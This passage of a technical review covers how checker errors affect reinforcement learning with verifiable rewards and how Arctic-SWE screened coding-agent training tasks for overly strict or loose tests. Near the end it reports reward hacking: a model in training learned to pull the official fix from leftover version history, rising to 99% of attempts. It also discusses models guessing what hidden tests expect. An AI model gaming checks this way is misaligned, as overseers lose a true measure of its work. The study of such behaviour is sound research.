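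The formula for the difference in advantages suggests a possible explanation. For a fixed J, it predicts that false acceptances weaken the signal more than false rejections do when a model solves fewer than half the problems, and less when it solves more than half. The Python model solved few of its problems, while small models do much better on school mathematics. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

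Errors in the reward may also affect skills outside the training task. Gupta and Joshi cite a training run that did not correct for these errors, in which a small Llama model's score on a separate set of science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9%.

### Correcting the training signal

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes adjusting the training algorithm to account for the checker's errors. Its example of a false rejection is a checker that marks the answer 12/36 wrong because the answer key has 1/3.

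The first version, called the backward correction, adjusts the reward so that its average is right. The standard formula is the one for correcting a benchmark score, applied to each reward:

corrected reward = (reward − a) / (1 − a − r).

On average, a correct attempt then earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The correction needs both error rates and, as with benchmark scores, becomes unstable when J is small. It has to come after the step that subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, which would otherwise cancel it.

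The second version, the forward correction, reweights the attempts so that the average update points in the right direction. It needs only the false rejection rate, which Cai and colleagues estimate during training with an appeal mechanism, in which a small language model rechecks some of the answers the rules rejected (about 10%, according to Gupta and Joshi).

In a test where false rejections depended on the answer's format, the corrected run scored 31.2 and the uncorrected run scored 20.4. The gain over an ordinary rule-based checker was smaller, between 1.2 and 2.8 points. Egashira and colleagues argue that the correction amounts to changing the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model.

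A correction based on an average error rate can't show which rejected attempts were correct. In the group of four, the second attempt still gets the same reward as the two wrong ones. If the checker always rejects decimals, the model still learns to avoid them. Using the appeal to overturn individual rejections, as Xu and colleagues do with their small judge, addresses this problem. Repairing the checker's rule for reading decimals is better still when the developer knows what is wrong.

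### Why the studies disagree

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi conclude that most of the apparent contradictions come from differences in the kind of error. One study they cite, *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025), reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a set of mathematics problems still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, close to the 75.9% it reached with accurate rewards.

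Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, got a much less reassuring result with wrong answer keys. A model trained on incorrect keys ended 8.5% to 10.0% less accurate than one trained on clean data, and did no better than a model rewarded only for using the right format. Gupta and Joshi explain that the wrong keys came from the model's own mistakes, so the checker rewarded errors the model already tended to make. A wrong key both rejects the true answer and accepts a false one, so this experiment is only weak evidence about the effects of a check that is merely too strict.

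The outcome also depends on the model and the training set-up, including the length of the run and whether it has a KL penalty. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed only 30% of the rewards, even though the theory predicts only slower learning at that error rate (J = 0.4).

The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Qwen models can improve even when the rewards are meaningless. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the same mathematics problems with purely random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with accurate ones. Models from other families improved little or got worse with random rewards. One suggested reason is that the Qwen model's earlier training data included many of the problems. If so, its ability to improve despite a bad checker may not extend to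 new problems or other models.

There is even less evidence on agents. Gupta and Joshi searched for work published up to September 2026 and found audits of the checks that grade agents, but no studies of how errors in those checks affect training.

### Screening the tasks that train coding agents

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since provided some of that evidence in *Arctic-SWE*. They trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to fix software bugs, using tasks that come from three public collections and have the same basic parts as SWE-bench tasks.

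The researchers started with 21,099 tasks. For 17,861 of them, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference solution. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, then examined each of these tasks by writing two kinds of patch and running the training tests on them:

- a plausible but wrong patch, which should fail;
- a correct patch that differs from the reference, which should pass.

If the wrong patch passed, the model labelled the tests too loose. If the correct patch failed, it labelled them too strict.

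| Collection | Tasks examined | Too strict | Too loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 3,515 | 8.0% | 28.1% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 5,308 | 23.1% | 21.8% |
| Scale-SWE | 9,038 | 18.1% | 35.5% |
| All | 17,861 | 17.6% | 30.0% |

Scale-SWE tried to prevent overly strict tests. It banned tests that directly call a function introduced by the reference solution, and it had a model write each issue from the finished tests. Nearly a fifth of the tests still seemed too strict.

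These labels are one model's judgements, and nobody independently reran the patches. The model could have mistaken a wrong patch for a correct one. It could also have missed strict tests, because a correct patch that the tests reject may exist even if the model didn't find one.

#### The waagent example

One of the strict tests comes from waagent, a program that manages virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to the issue, the command `waagent -help` doesn't list an option called `-show-configuration`. In simplified form, the test is:

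```python
message = usage()
assert "-show-configuration" in message
```

The original `usage()` function prints the help text. The reference solution changed it to return the text as a string, and the test requires this change. The screening model added the missing option to the printed text and confirmed that `waagent -help` displayed it, but its patch got a reward of 0.

In training, every solution of this kind would count as a failure. If one attempt happened to make `usage()` return the text, it would get a large positive advantage for a change the user never requested. A test that ran `waagent -help` and read its output would accept both designs.

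Liu and colleagues dropped such tasks because adding the requirement to the issue would have turned "fix this bug" into an instruction to copy the reference. They rewrote the issue only when the missing requirement was legitimate behaviour that a user could see. One issue called for the project generator Cookiecutter to stop deleting existing files when a particular kind of script failed. The tests also required it to keep the files after another kind of failure, so the rewritten issue covers both. They kept 7,500 tasks in total, including 1,233 with rewritten issues.

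#### What the training comparisons measured

In the first comparison, one copy of the 4-billion-parameter model trained on the 7,500 screened tasks and another on 7,500 tasks drawn mostly from those the screening had rejected. Both sets had the same mixture of collections. The model trained on screened tasks scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at all five points of comparison. By step 250, all eight of its attempts had passed on 35.3% of its training tasks, compared with 23.8% for the other model.

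Screening therefore helped, but this experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from removing strict tests, because screening also removed tasks with loose tests, tests of the wrong behaviour or faulty reference solutions.

The second comparison isolated the effect of loose tests. Two copies of the model trained on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original loose tests and one with stricter versions. The copy with stricter tests scored 59.1% after 200 steps, while the copy with loose tests never exceeded 55.5% in its first 350 steps. The copy with stricter tests had mastered fewer training tasks by step 250 (29.0% against 40.9%), presumably because wrong solutions no longer passed.

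This result supports stricter tests only when the added requirements are fair. The researchers told the model that wrote the tests to check only what followed from the issue or from the project's established behaviour. They didn't train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with overspecified tests and the other with loosened ones. Most of their comparisons also used a single training run per condition.

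### Do strict tests teach models to guess?

A model trained on many overspecified tests might learn to match what the test's author probably wrote instead of what the user needs. It might choose the most predictable function name, both print and return a value, or copy the usual wording of a library's error messages. No published experiment appears to show that overspecified tests cause this.

Indirect evidence makes it plausible that strict tests in training teach models to reason about hidden tests. Egashira and colleagues' models learned an unstated rule about format or language from rewards alone. In the Django task that required `edit_only`, GPT-5.2 reasoned about which behaviour the hidden tests would check. This shows that a model can reason about hidden tests, but not that strict tests in training taught it to.

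Liu and colleagues also observed a model learning to look for the hidden solution. In one run, the project's later version history was still available and contained the official fix. The share of attempts that used a command to reach into that history rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. These attempts earned more reward, and the researchers had to remove the history to stop them. This would have happened with fair tests too, since they also accept the official fix. But an overspecified test makes looking up the fix more valuable, because an honest solution may fail.

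Ordinary benchmark scores can't show whether a model has become better at fixing bugs or only at guessing the names and messages that tests expect. SWE-bench Verified, for example, also contains overspecified tests, so either improvement could raise a model's score.

A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with overspecified tests and one with loosened versions. Both copies would then attempt new tasks whose tests accept any correct design. Researchers could compare how many bugs each copy fixed and how often it added details that the task didn't request. The 3,143 tasks that Liu and colleagues labelled too strict would be a good place to start, once someone had confirmed the labels and loosened the tests.
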